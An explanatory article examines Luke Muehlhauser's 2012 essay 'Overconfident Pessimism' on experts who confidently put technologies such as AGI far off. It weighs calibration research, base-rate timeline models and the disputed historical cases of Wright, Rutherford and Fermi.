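# Luke Muehlhauser's "Overconfident Pessimism": Failed Predictions That Technologies Were Far Off or Impossible

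## What does "Overconfident Pessimism" argue?

*Overconfident Pessimism* (2012) is a short essay by Luke Muehlhauser about people who are too confident that a technology will not arrive soon, or ever, an error he calls "overconfident pessimism". He posted it under the username lukeprog on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence, on 24 November 2012 UTC (GreaterWrong, 2012). At the time, he ran the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the following year.

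The institute's main concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. It argued for starting work early because AGI might arrive within decades, and a common reply was that AGI was too far off to worry about. On 13 November, according to GreaterWrong, Muehlhauser had posted "How can I reduce existential risk from AI?" A reader who felt sure that AGI was a century away had little reason to ask that question. The later essay does not explain why the timing matters. It uses only the term "AI", and Muehlhauser gives no date of his own for its arrival.

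"Overconfident Pessimism" draws on two ideas from the psychology of judgment. Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person's 60% predictions come true 60% of the time. The overconfidence effect is the finding that people's stated confidence usually exceeds their accuracy. Researchers measure it over many judgments because a single failure proves little, since someone who is 90% sure should still be wrong one time in ten.

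### The quotations and the complaint

The essay opens with three quotations. The mathematician George Pólya allows that a machine could draw deductive conclusions but thinks nobody can ever build one that draws probabilistic inferences. (Muehlhauser added the words "deductive" and "probabilistic" in brackets.) According to a caption, the remark came 34 years before the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1988 work on probabilistic reasoning in AI. The physicist Ernest Rutherford says in 1933 that anyone who expects a source of power from transforming atoms "is talking moonshine". The essay dates this to 18 years before the first nuclear reactor went online. The third quotation is from a 1908 speech by Wilbur Wright, who recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, and Wright said he had distrusted his own predictions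 ever since.

Muehlhauser concludes from these cases that startling insights are hard to predict. In a note, he credits Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala with distinguishing insight from grind. Grind is progress through steady work, and people predict it fairly well. Video games, for example, tend to come out late but seldom absurdly late. Insight needs a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala give the examples of the Riemann hypothesis and the P versus NP problem, both unsolved at the time, and say mathematicians rarely predicted when they would be solved. On this view, Pólya and Rutherford could not have said when probabilistic computing or nuclear power would come, and their scientific training probably kept them from trying. Muehlhauser finds it odd that the same training did not stop them from predicting what would not come.

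Muehlhauser then complains about present-day scientists. He says he occasionally talks with "some of the smartest scientists in the world", especially computer scientists. They usually avoid confident predictions that some difficult technology will arrive soon, and they agree that the future is very hard to predict, but then they immediately put a specific technology more than 50 years away. Muehlhauser doesn't name or quote these scientists or say how many there were, so readers have only his word for how often this happens and how firmly they spoke. He also doesn't say which technology they had in mind, though he later gives AI and nuclear fusion as examples.

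Muehlhauser argues that people contradict themselves if they claim to know little about the future and also "set strong lower bounds on technology development times", meaning they claim that a technology will take at least some number of years. (The essay puts the sentence this comes from in quotation marks, and almost the same words appear in a reader's comment beneath it, one of several that led Muehlhauser to revise the text.) For example, a scientist who is 95% sure that AGI is more than 50 years away is making a strong claim about half a century of research, because that leaves only 5% for every way AGI might come sooner, including ways nobody has thought of. Whether this conflicts with "the future is hard to predict" depends on what the scientist means by that phrase.

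Most of the predictions Muehlhauser criticizes therefore say that a technology is far off rather than impossible. Pólya's "never" and Rutherford's "moonshine" deny that the thing can be done at all, but Wright and the unnamed scientists gave a number of years. Muehlhauser also doesn't claim that people underrate every technology. In the essay's only mention of space travel, he says people predicted the moon landing well, since it looked a few years off five years beforehand. He added this qualification after a commenter called JoshuaZ objected to the essay's quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had said that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a century away, and still looked that way when they were five years away. JoshuaZ argued that Yudkowsky had picked examples to suit his point, and offered the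 moon landing as a counterexample.

### Why a sceptic might make this error

Muehlhauser suggests that Wright was too pessimistic about flight because he was "zoomed in" on the difficulty of the problem. Muehlhauser doesn't think the scientists always want the technology to be distant, since Wright had every reason to hope for early flight. Wright could see no solution, and took this lack of knowledge for positive information that flight was extremely hard. The two are easy to confuse while working on a problem. Calculating that no available engine is light enough gives an engineer evidence of difficulty, but running out of ideas is mostly evidence about the present stock of ideas, and a new one may turn up next year or in a hundred years.

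A second suggestion is that asserting AI will not come soon feels like the caution scientists learn in training, because the sentence contains a "not". Doubting that AI will come soon feels equally cautious, but it is a much weaker claim. A person can doubt that AI is near by giving early arrival a probability of, say, 40%, which commits them to very little. To assert that it is not near, they must put the probability close to zero, which takes as much evidence as putting it close to one.

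Muehlhauser also suspects "some Near-Far stuff", LessWrong shorthand for a psychological theory that links abstractness with distance. People think of remote events in abstract terms, and he suspects the reverse also happens, so that fusion and AI feel far away in time because they feel abstract. However, a forecaster who expects a technology in 40 to 60 years and then learns how little anyone knows about the problem should widen the range at both ends, perhaps to between 10 and 200 years, rather than shift it all later as if ignorance were evidence of delay. The wider range makes early arrival more likely than before.

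These explanations are conjectures, and the essay hedges them with "may also be" and "probably". A commenter offered a rival explanation that doesn't involve mistaken beliefs. On this account, scientists are playing the role of the dutiful sceptic. They have to call things distant unless they have strong information to the contrary, because a failed prediction of success makes a person sound like "a mere enthusiast", while a failed denial does no harm to their prestige. The commenter compared the sceptic's pose to a serious frown and the enthusiast's to a childish smile. "We know very little about the future" and "AI is fifty years off" both suit the sceptic's role, so scientists agree with both because they are following a rule about which sentences to accept, without a coherent estimate behind either.

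This account explains how a clever person can make the two statements seconds apart, which Muehlhauser's suggestions do not. It could also be tested. If the scientists are playing a role, they should give quite different odds when asked to bet money on a date, though nobody in the discussion reported trying this. If the commenter is right, exercises that improve private judgment will do little good, because private judgment is not producing the statements, and keeping a public tally of failed denials would help more.

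### The remedies

Muehlhauser's first piece of advice is to "consider the opposite" by asking why one's initial judgment might be wrong. The essay takes this advice from *Debiasing*, Larrick's 2004 survey of the field. Larrick explains that people judge from a narrow sample of evidence, whatever comes to mind by association, and that asking this question widens the sample.

It can also strengthen the view it is meant to weaken. Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues (2007), in *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight*, quote the same question from Larrick and argue that people notice how hard it was to find reasons as well as the reasons themselves. Someone who struggles to think of counterarguments infers that there are few. In one experiment they review, students estimated their chances in their first psychology exam, either 28 days or a few minutes before it. They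 first listed zero, three or twelve thoughts about either succeeding or failing. Three thoughts were easy to list and moved the estimates in the expected direction. Twelve were hard to list and had the opposite effect, so students who listed twelve thoughts about failing were more confident.

That result is awkward for Muehlhauser's purpose, because a researcher who sees no way to build a flying machine will find it hard to list possible ways, and may take that difficulty as confirmation that flight is far off. Asking for two or three reasons would be safer than asking for a dozen.

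Several of the comments discuss a variant called the premortem, in which the members of a team imagine that their project has already failed and explain why. One commenter reversed this for pessimists, who would imagine that it is twenty years from now and the technology exists, then ask how it came about. Another replied that such exercises had never given them a new thought, which is the difficulty that Schwarz and colleagues warn about. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, give the method some support, citing a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that people who look back on a failure, even an imaginary one, tend to identify causes that they miss when looking forward. But they recommend the method against excessive optimism and add that it needs more research. Using it against pessimism is the commenter's own extension. This reversed version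 only pushes estimates up, so it would also raise those of people whose scepticism was sound.

The essay's one numerical result is that when people give a low and a high figure and are 80% sure the truth lies between them, it does so only 30% to 40% of the time. This comes from Soll and Klayman (2004), *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, who asked questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. They traced the failure mainly to ranges that were too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as good calibration required. People did better when they gave the two figures in separate steps, one figure that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high and another that they thought had a 10% chance of being too low. Each step made them look for separate reasons, and the share of ranges that contained the truth rose to nearly 60%, still well short of 80%.

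For technology forecasts, the low figure is the interesting one because it is the lower bound on the arrival date. A forecaster who must name the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of existing has to think about how it could come early, while one who says "more than 50 years" can avoid doing so. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author give the share of ranges that contained the true answer as 39% for the single question and 57% for the split one. As a rough estimate, if the misses fell evenly on both sides, the low figure was too high about three times in ten with the single question and one time in five with the split one, when it should have been too high one time in ten.

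Those rates come from quiz questions, and there are reasons to expect less overconfidence in a yes-or-no claim such as "no AGI within 50 years". Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers. Mandelkern and a co-author argue that when people are asked for a range, they are tempted to put being informative ahead of being right, as they do in conversation, where "around ten guests" is more useful than "between 3 and 30". They cite a study in which people gave ten ranges, each supposedly 90% certain, and then guessed that only six were correct, which suggests that narrow ranges are poor evidence of what people believe.

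However, experts forecasting in their own field do no better with ranges. Soll and colleagues describe a nine-year study in which corporate finance chiefs forecast the yearly return of the American stock market, and their 80% ranges contained the result 33% of the time. The same review lists two further ways to widen ranges: spreading probability over a series of small bins, and forecasting intermediate dates before the final one, which makes the final date feel further off and less certain. In a reply printed in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron similarly concluded from the literature that no mathematical correction will work consistently, but that some psychological manipulations "might help a lot".

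Muehlhauser's other main remedy is calibration training, which means writing down predictions with a degree of confidence, checking later which came true, and repeating. Weather forecasters are the model because they learn every week whether they were right. Muehlhauser recommends recording predictions on the website PredictionBook and including plenty of negative ones, meaning predictions that something will not happen, or not before a given date. People who record only what they expect to happen get no feedback on their denials. One commenter had noticed that PredictionBook's users were well calibrated on average except at 0% and 100%, the confidence levels that flat denials express. The essay does not catalogue cases itself, but it closes with links to six lists of failed negative predictions and suggests that reading them may help.

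One reader asked how anyone could know that feedback on predictions about next week improves forecasts about the next thirty years. Muehlhauser conceded that nobody could know this with much confidence but thought it likely, because most people are badly overconfident and training lowers their confidence. Muehlhauser reasoned that training would have to lower it far too much to make them as underconfident as they had been overconfident. Several studies showed training in one domain carrying over to another, Muehlhauser added, but he knew of none showing this for short-term to long-term predictions. Another commenter suggested a reason it might carry over: if training teaches people to be honest about how much evidence they have, the thinness of the evidence should matter rather than the time horizon.

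The classic experiments only partly support this reply. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received full feedback after each session. They improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions gave the same pattern. Training therefore works quickly, which favours Muehlhauser, but it transfers unevenly even among tasks that people complete at a desk in one sitting. Soll and colleagues write more bluntly that such training "does not transfer easily", and they cite a finding that well-calibrated experts who move to unfamiliar topics do as badly as everyone else. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's statement that training "in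 any domain seems to reduce overconfidence in general".

Muehlhauser returned to long-range prediction seven years later, as a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He looked for studies of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and learned very little from them. The best research on forecasting skill came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but most forecasts in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project looked only one to six months ahead. An earlier Tetlock study had asked experts about events 10 and 25 years away. Few of those forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the main results in 2005, and Muehlhauser doubted that more than a handful of the experts, if any, had done calibration training, so their record could not settle the reader's question. Older long-range forecasts were even less useful because forecasters had rarely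 given probabilities.

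## Is it contradictory to call the future unpredictable and AI distant?

Nobody can check the scientists' forecasts for decades, but anyone can test now whether the two things they say conflict. Set out in steps, the argument in *Overconfident Pessimism* runs as follows:

1. The scientist says that nobody can predict well when a difficult technology will arrive.
2. Someone who cannot predict the date should spread their belief over a wide range of dates, early as well as late.
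3. AGI is a difficult technology, so the scientist should give a fair amount of probability to its arriving within 50 years.
4. The scientist is nearly certain that it will take more than 50 years.

The third and fourth statements conflict. The step from "a wide range of dates" to "a fair amount of probability" is doubtful, because a wide range can put either a lot of probability or very little before the 50-year mark. The essay gives no figures that would show which is the case.

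### What the confidence implies

Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year. A scientist who is 90% sure that AGI is more than 50 years away must then put that yearly chance at about 0.2% (0.9979^50 ≈ 0.90). The median wait is about 330 years, so a scientist speaking in 2012 would be giving even odds that AGI still won't exist in the 2340s. At 95% confidence, the median wait is nearly 680 years. The scientist can avoid these figures by saying that the yearly chance is tiny now and will rise steeply later, but that requires knowing a lot about how the field will develop.

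Someone who doesn't even know the order of magnitude might spread their belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 500 years. The stretch from 5 to 50 years then has the same probability as the stretch from 50 to 500, so AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years. If they extend the scale to 50,000 years, it has four such stretches and the chance falls to 25%. To lower it to 10%, they would have to extend the scale to 50 billion years, more than three times the age of the universe. Raising the bottom of the original scale to 40 years would lower the chance to about 9%, but this assumes that AGI cannot arrive in the first 40 years, which is most of what the scientist set out to claim.

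Extending the scale also complicates Muehlhauser's advice to widen one's range when ignorant. Widening a narrow, distant forecast raises the probability it gives to early arrival, but extending the far end of a range that already starts early lowers that probability. A person can therefore become less sure when a technology will arrive and more sure that it won't arrive early.

### Starting from a base rate

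A forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often something happens in similar cases, instead of picking a range. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and that AGI has not arrived.

The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that AGI has the same unknown chance of arriving each year and starts by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely. As of 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year, which Davidson considers far too high. He prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific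 field is trying to build.

If the first-year chance is 1 in X and n years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next m years is m / (X − 1 + n + m) in the version of the model that Davidson favours. Putting in 56 years of failure shows what someone should have thought in 2012, when Muehlhauser published the essay:

| First-year chance in 1956 | Chance, in 2012, of AGI within 50 years |
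|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% |
| 1 in 300 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

The third row is a serious problem for Muehlhauser's argument. One in 300 is Davidson's central value, and a scientist who used it could, without contradiction, admit to knowing almost nothing about how AGI would come about and be 88% sure that it was more than 50 years away.

However, the result depends heavily on the first-year chance, which Davidson chose by judgment. It also depends on what counts as a trial. When he counted growth in the number of researchers or in computing power instead of calendar years, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose two- to fourfold, because both were growing quickly. His combined estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with plausible values for 2100 from 5% to 35%. He also found that the lack of AGI so far only weakly supports very low estimates. In his model,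 the chance by 2036 can be much below 5% only if one expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson deliberately left out what researchers know about AI's progress, and adding such evidence can change the lower bound a great deal. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone with a broad distribution over arrival dates. His own distribution for "transformative AI" has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines the term as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, Ord is 90% sure that transformative AI is at least three years away, and less sure of any longer wait.

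A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion of AGI timelines denied that there is any default probability distribution. On this view, someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within ten years may be wrong but isn't overconfident merely for saying so, because there is no neutral forecast to compare theirs with. The same applies to someone who is 90% sure that AGI is more than 50 years off. Both still have to give reasons for their forecasts, and that will be hard for a scientist who has just said that nobody can predict such things.

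### The withdrawn accusation

The essay originally called the scientists overconfident. A reader asked how anyone could say this without counting the pessimistic predictions that had come true. Another reader answered that nobody could, but that the scientists' two claims were still incoherent. Muehlhauser explained that he had shifted from the everyday sense of "overconfidence", more confidence than a person's information supports, to the psychologists' sense. He revised the essay to say only that the scientists "might be" overconfident, and added a footnote saying that he couldn't conclude that they were without knowing how their other predictions had turned out.

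Even a well-calibrated scientist will sometimes be wrong to call a technology distant or impossible, and would look foolish if judged by a list of only those mistakes. The charge of contradiction doesn't depend on the scientist's record, but it is weaker because it doesn't show which statement to give up. Muehlhauser would like the scientist to give up the 50-year prediction. The scientist could instead take back "the future is very hard to predict" and say that exact dates are hard to predict while large obstacles are easy to see. Either change removes the contradiction without showing when AGI will arrive.

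A denial can also be reasonable and still turn out wrong. The LessWrong post *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* asked readers for an example where scientists wrongly called something impossible or extremely difficult, but the argument that it was possible would have been weaker given what was known at the time. The post proposed not counting a denial as wrong if the technology then took more than about seventy years to arrive. A reader replied that continental drift is the usual example, though that is a geological theory rather than a technology.

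### Insight, grind and the difficulty of telling them apart

Muehlhauser's complaint was about technologies that depend on insight. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) argued that forecasts of insight need much larger error bars than forecasts of "grind", meaning progress through sustained ordinary work. They thought AI was harder to forecast than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, while nobody knew which insights AI needed. The problem would be less severe if any one of several insights were enough for AI, but they wanted good grounds for assuming this.

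They also say that a forecast based on grind deserves acceptance only if the forecaster has shown that grind is enough. They found this step missing from many arguments that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. Those arguments were mostly optimistic, but a pessimist who estimates that 50 years of steady work remain needs the same step. (The paper is better known for finding that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable forecasts. That finding rests on a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported with the two researchers' agreement. The distinction between insight and grind doesn't depend on it.)

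Commenters on Muehlhauser's essay doubted that anyone could tell in advance whether a technology requires new insight or only grind. One suggested that nuclear fusion might be achievable by grind alone, in which case engineers could estimate how long it would take. But that estimate would probably be too pessimistic, because it would leave out any new ideas that could shorten the work. Another thought the line between insight and grind might be especially blurred before a technology's details are known. If so, calling AGI "insight-based" is itself a forecast about how AGI will come about, and people who know little about the future should not be very sure of it.

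One commenter did suggest that a problem shows signs of really being far off when much simpler problems of the same kind also look far off. The commenter's example was the Riemann hypothesis, where even the easier results that mathematicians expected to prove first seemed out of reach. In contrast, the commenter said, mathematicians began seriously discussing the classification of finite simple groups, a huge project in algebra, once Daniel Gorenstein had a specific plan for it. The commenter didn't know how to apply the test to AI, because it was unclear whether the practical successes of machine learning counted as simpler versions of the same problem.

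### When confident pessimism is reasonable

Another commenter asked how to recognize when confident pessimism is justified, and gave some examples. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can square the circle with a ruler and compass. Perpetual motion would break the conservation of energy. We can almost as safely rule out practical travel at close to the speed of light in the near future, because physicists know both what it requires and what every practical means of propulsion can deliver. Whatever the engine design, bringing one kilogram to 90% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT release.

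Muehlhauser agreed that the question was important but said he hadn't wanted to tackle it in the essay. He also suggested that a pessimistic forecast would deserve more confidence if it came from a model with many parts whose probabilities could be checked against data, because people predict better with such models. The most detailed model of AI's arrival that he knew of was the Singularity Institute's own, *The Uncertain Future*, and he admitted that its parts were still too large to check easily. By that standard, nobody in 2012 had a model that could justify great confidence that AI was either near or distant.

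The essayist Gwern Branwen explains in *Technology Forecasting* why such confidence is usually hard to justify. A critic typically describes a technology as a chain in which every link must hold, finds a weak link and concludes that the technology will fail. That is fair criticism of one design, but engineers can replace the weak link, work around it, or build something else that does the same job. A critic of the Wright brothers could have been right that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but wrong to conclude that people could not fly. A technology needs only one route to succeed, so a critic who confidently denies that it will must rule out all of them. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 41% chance that at least one works.

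Branwen applies the same reasoning to proofs of impossibility. A theorem may show that a problem such as predicting how proteins fold is intractable in the worst case, but users need good answers only for the cases that occur in nature. So a correct proof may not settle whether the problem can be solved well enough for practical use.

He allows two exceptions. The first is a proof that rules out every route at once, such as one from the laws of physics. Showing that the brain loses the relevant information within hours of death would be enough to rule out cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Multiplying 10% chances for four steps to get 1 in 10,000 would not be enough if each step had alternatives. The second exception is a step that every version of a technology has to pass through. Branwen compares two ways of producing highly optimized human genomes.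 Iterated embryo selection means turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again over several generations, and there is probably only one effective way to do this. Chemists can assemble a genome from scratch in many ways, so Branwen expected genome synthesis to win despite embryo selection's head start.

The 41% figure depends on the routes being independent. If all five face the same obstacle, the chance that any of them works may be little better than 10%. Flying cars, which came up in the comments on Muehlhauser's essay, seem to be an example. Engineers have built small aircraft that can drive on roads, but a commenter pointed out that a transport system based on any design would face problems of safety, automation and policy. Branwen's argument is also stronger against "never" than against "not for 50 years", because a technology with many routes can still arrive late if all of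 them are long.

The charge of contradiction is strongest against denials that leave almost no room for error. In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, published an online calculator in which users estimated the chance of dangerous superintelligence within a century. The lowest answer available was 0.01%, and some people objected that this was far too high. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at one in a million or less. To justify that figure, a person would have to be able to make a million equally difficult forecasts and get only about one wrong. Making that many would take more than five years at one a minute, eight hours a day. In quiz experiments, people who say they have only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong are wrong about 5% of the time.

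A one-in-a-million estimate also has to cover every route to AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far cleverer than anyone alive today, and a 1% chance that they would then build human-level AI before the century ends. That route alone has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate for all routes combined. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can be this sure of losing because they know how many tickets there are and that only one will win.

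## Do the historical cases show that experts are too pessimistic?

Sceptics may have a bad record even if they don't contradict themselves. Several later writers argue that their record is bad, and they repeatedly cite the same few cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) cites Wright, Rutherford and the physicist Enrico Fermi, as does Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Wright also appears in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

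In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird went through Ord's and Yudkowsky's cases one by one. Aird agreed with most of their conclusions but thought the cases supported them less clearly than either writer implied.

### Wright's fifty years

All the evidence for Wright's remark comes from the brothers' later recollections, which disagree. Wilbur gave the fifty-year version on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris, according to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. Elsewhere he wrote that he had expected men to fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". Orville later remembered him saying "not within a thousand years". *Not within a Thousand Years*, a history page hosted by Mississippi State University, compares the growing number to the fish that got away. Time magazine has printed the thousand-year version as fact. The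 2025 supplement also uses it, although Yudkowsky said fifty years in 2017.

Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so "fifty years" and "not within our lifetime" are roughly the same forecast. The thousand-year figure looks like an embellishment.

Aird suggests that Wright may have made up the 1908 story to make the achievement sound more remarkable, misremembered it in a way that improved the story, or been venting frustration rather than forecasting. Even if Wright meant the prediction, he made it once, in private, during years of work, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts make in public. A commenter objected that Aird had no evidence for any of these readings.

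The events of that summer make both real doubt and frustration plausible. The brothers' new glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, and once it nearly crashed with Wilbur aboard. They went home almost ready to give up, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* recounts. They then built a wind tunnel, and by mid-December they had traced the main fault to Smeaton's coefficient, a number in the lift equation that engineers had accepted for almost 150 years.

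Muehlhauser argues that Wright mistook his own ignorance for evidence that flight was hard. This is only partly right, because Wright's glider produced less lift than he had calculated, which was evidence of difficulty. His mistake was to overestimate how long the difficulty would last, and he had overcome much of it within about four months.

### Rutherford's moonshine

The Times reported Rutherford's speech on 12 September 1933, and *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, reproduces the passage. Rutherford was discussing experiments with a new particle accelerator's proton beam. He acknowledged that a single reaction might release far more energy than the proton had supplied, but said "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". The version in *Overconfident Pessimism* lacks this sentence. Europhysics News (2011) calls the moonshine remark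 true of a single reaction. A chain reaction removes the problem because each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others.

The context excuses only part of Rutherford's remark, because he went on to dismiss "anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of the atoms". This dismissal covers every method, including those nobody had tried. He was right about one method but wrong to rule out the others, which is the mistake Branwen warns against.

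The dismissal irritated the physicist Leo Szilard, who started looking for a way around it. Ord writes that Szilard discovered the idea of the chain reaction "the very next morning", but adds in a footnote that the exact timing is disputed, as is how much of the puzzle he had solved. Szilard hadn't solved all of it, since Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't do the experiments that revealed nuclear fission until 1938.

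Aird thought Rutherford's error was less surprising because his dismissal provoked the discovery, which wasn't otherwise about to happen. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the story is a fine example of unpredictability because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would set off a historic discovery. The commenter added that it would be even more alarming if expert denials regularly had this effect, because the technologies experts dismissed most firmly would then be the most likely to arrive. Aird accepted that the reply had some merit but doubted that forecasts systematically backfire.

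Rutherford may not have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy, and played down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes him as afraid that people would unlock this energy before they had learned to live in peace. Ord replies that the public still could not trust what the leading authority said. Aird thinks this lesson applies mainly where experts have a motive to hide their views. The speech can also be explained without a hidden motive, since a physicist looking at proton beams in 1933 had good reason to be discouraged.

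Muehlhauser's essay also misdates the first reactor. Fermi's team ran one in Chicago on 2 December 1942, nine years after the speech. The essay's figure of 18 years fits 1951, when a reactor first generated electricity. Rutherford was talking about a source of power, so 1951 is a reasonable date for judging his prediction. By that standard, someone who said in 1933 that atomic power was at least 15 years away would have been right.

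### Fermi's ten per cent

In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Isidor Rabi, another physicist in the room, objected that a patient would not call a ten per cent chance of dying remote. Less than four years later, Fermi was in charge of the Chicago reactor.

Aird points out that Fermi may have been well calibrated, and this may have been the one time in ten that something he gave a 10% chance turns out to be true. Nobody can tell without a fair sample of his other predictions. *There's No Fire Alarm* describes the same estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, which sounds much more like a blunder. Yudkowsky adds that a year later Fermi said useful atomic power was fifty years off, but admits losing the citation, so that claim is weak evidence.

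A commenter replied to Aird that "remote" misleads listeners whatever probability the speaker has in mind. If experts who privately believe the chance is 10% have an incentive to say "remote", the public cannot learn from them whether a technology is close. Aird answered that it still matters whether the wording or the estimate is wrong, because asking for a number fixes bad wording but may make a bad estimate worse by giving people a precise wrong figure to hold on to. The commenter also thought the exact figure didn't matter, because Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely four years before he produced one and so must have lacked most of the information he needed.

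Yudkowsky had been less critical of Fermi in 2013. *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* concedes that every practical route to nuclear weapons may have depended on uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. If there had been much less of it, a bomb might have been almost impossible, so 10% may have been a sensible estimate in 1939.

This is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, in which he argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before. He says that people who predicted flight was decades away were sometimes right, but that they would have said the same thing if it had been close. On that view, Fermi could have been reasonable even if the result surprised him.

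When Yudkowsky asked readers for more such cases in the 2013 post, he could think of only one other, Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was around sixty million years old. Kelvin worked carefully from the physics of his day, which did not include nuclear reactions. But his mistake was not about technology, which was the kind Yudkowsky wanted.

The best candidate from readers was graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Physicists had solid theoretical reasons to think that two-dimensional crystals were unstable, until Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene in 2004. Another reader replied that the theory was essentially correct, since a loose sheet readily rolls up, but that the sceptics had inexcusably forgotten that someone could put the sheet on a backing. Like Rutherford, they had good evidence against one method and applied it to all methods.

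The search covered only one discussion thread. But if carefully argued denials seldom fail, the famous failures are mostly careless remarks, and they are a poor guide to how much to trust a sceptic who has worked through the alternatives.

### Denials of flight and space travel

Ord writes that the list of eminent scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away is so familiar "as to be cliché", but names none of the scientists. Yudkowsky linked to an unsourced list. Aird checked its first and last quotations and could substantiate only the first, since the last turned up only on other pages that used it for inspiration. Readers of Muehlhauser's essay had made the same complaint about the lists it links to. One added that some entries may describe the technology of the time rather than predict anything, since there may have been little demand for computers as they existed in 1943.

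Some of the famous quotations are genuine. In October 1903 the New York Times published "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", which the 2025 supplement quotes at length. Based on how long birds took to evolve wings, the article concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights flew about two months later. *A Legacy of Greatness*, published by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, quotes the Washington Post of December 24, 1897: "It is a fact that man can't fly."

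These were newspapers, though, so their errors are weak evidence about experts. The errors do fit Wilbur Wright's recollection, in a 1909 deposition quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, that people commonly treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". Fred Kelly's *They Wouldn't Believe* (1955) is about the many journalists who went on doubting after the Wrights had flown. Their doubt was a failure to believe the news rather than a failed forecast, and Yudkowsky attributes some of the late denials to the slower spread of knowledge at the time.

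The best-known denial of space travel is also genuine, and also comes from the New York Times. In January 1920 an editorial mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum, with nothing to push against. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. But the expert in this case was Goddard, the optimist, who had the physics right.

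In reply to JoshuaZ's objection about the moon landing, Muehlhauser named two more technologies that people anticipated: computers that could beat the best human chess players, and self-driving cars. In all three cases, observers could watch partial successes. Outsiders had much less evidence about flight and nuclear energy, which may be why those examples appear in the argument so often.

### What a handful of cases can show

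Aird's most general objection is selection bias. Ord and Yudkowsky probably went looking for failures, or already knew of some because other people had gone looking. Suppose experts have made 1,000 confident denials. There would be ten failures if 1% were wrong and 990 if 99% were wrong. A writer who needs four good stories could find them in either case, so the stories barely help to show which error rate is closer to the truth. Aird even thought that several writers' use of the same murky cases might be a weak sign that clear failures are rare.

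One commenter suspected that Aird was applying too strict a standard. A defender can find some reason to call almost any failed prediction a joke, a private aside or a misquotation, and the average expert prediction of the twentieth century was probably no better. This is a fair warning, but a critic who dismisses such details can apply too lenient a standard.

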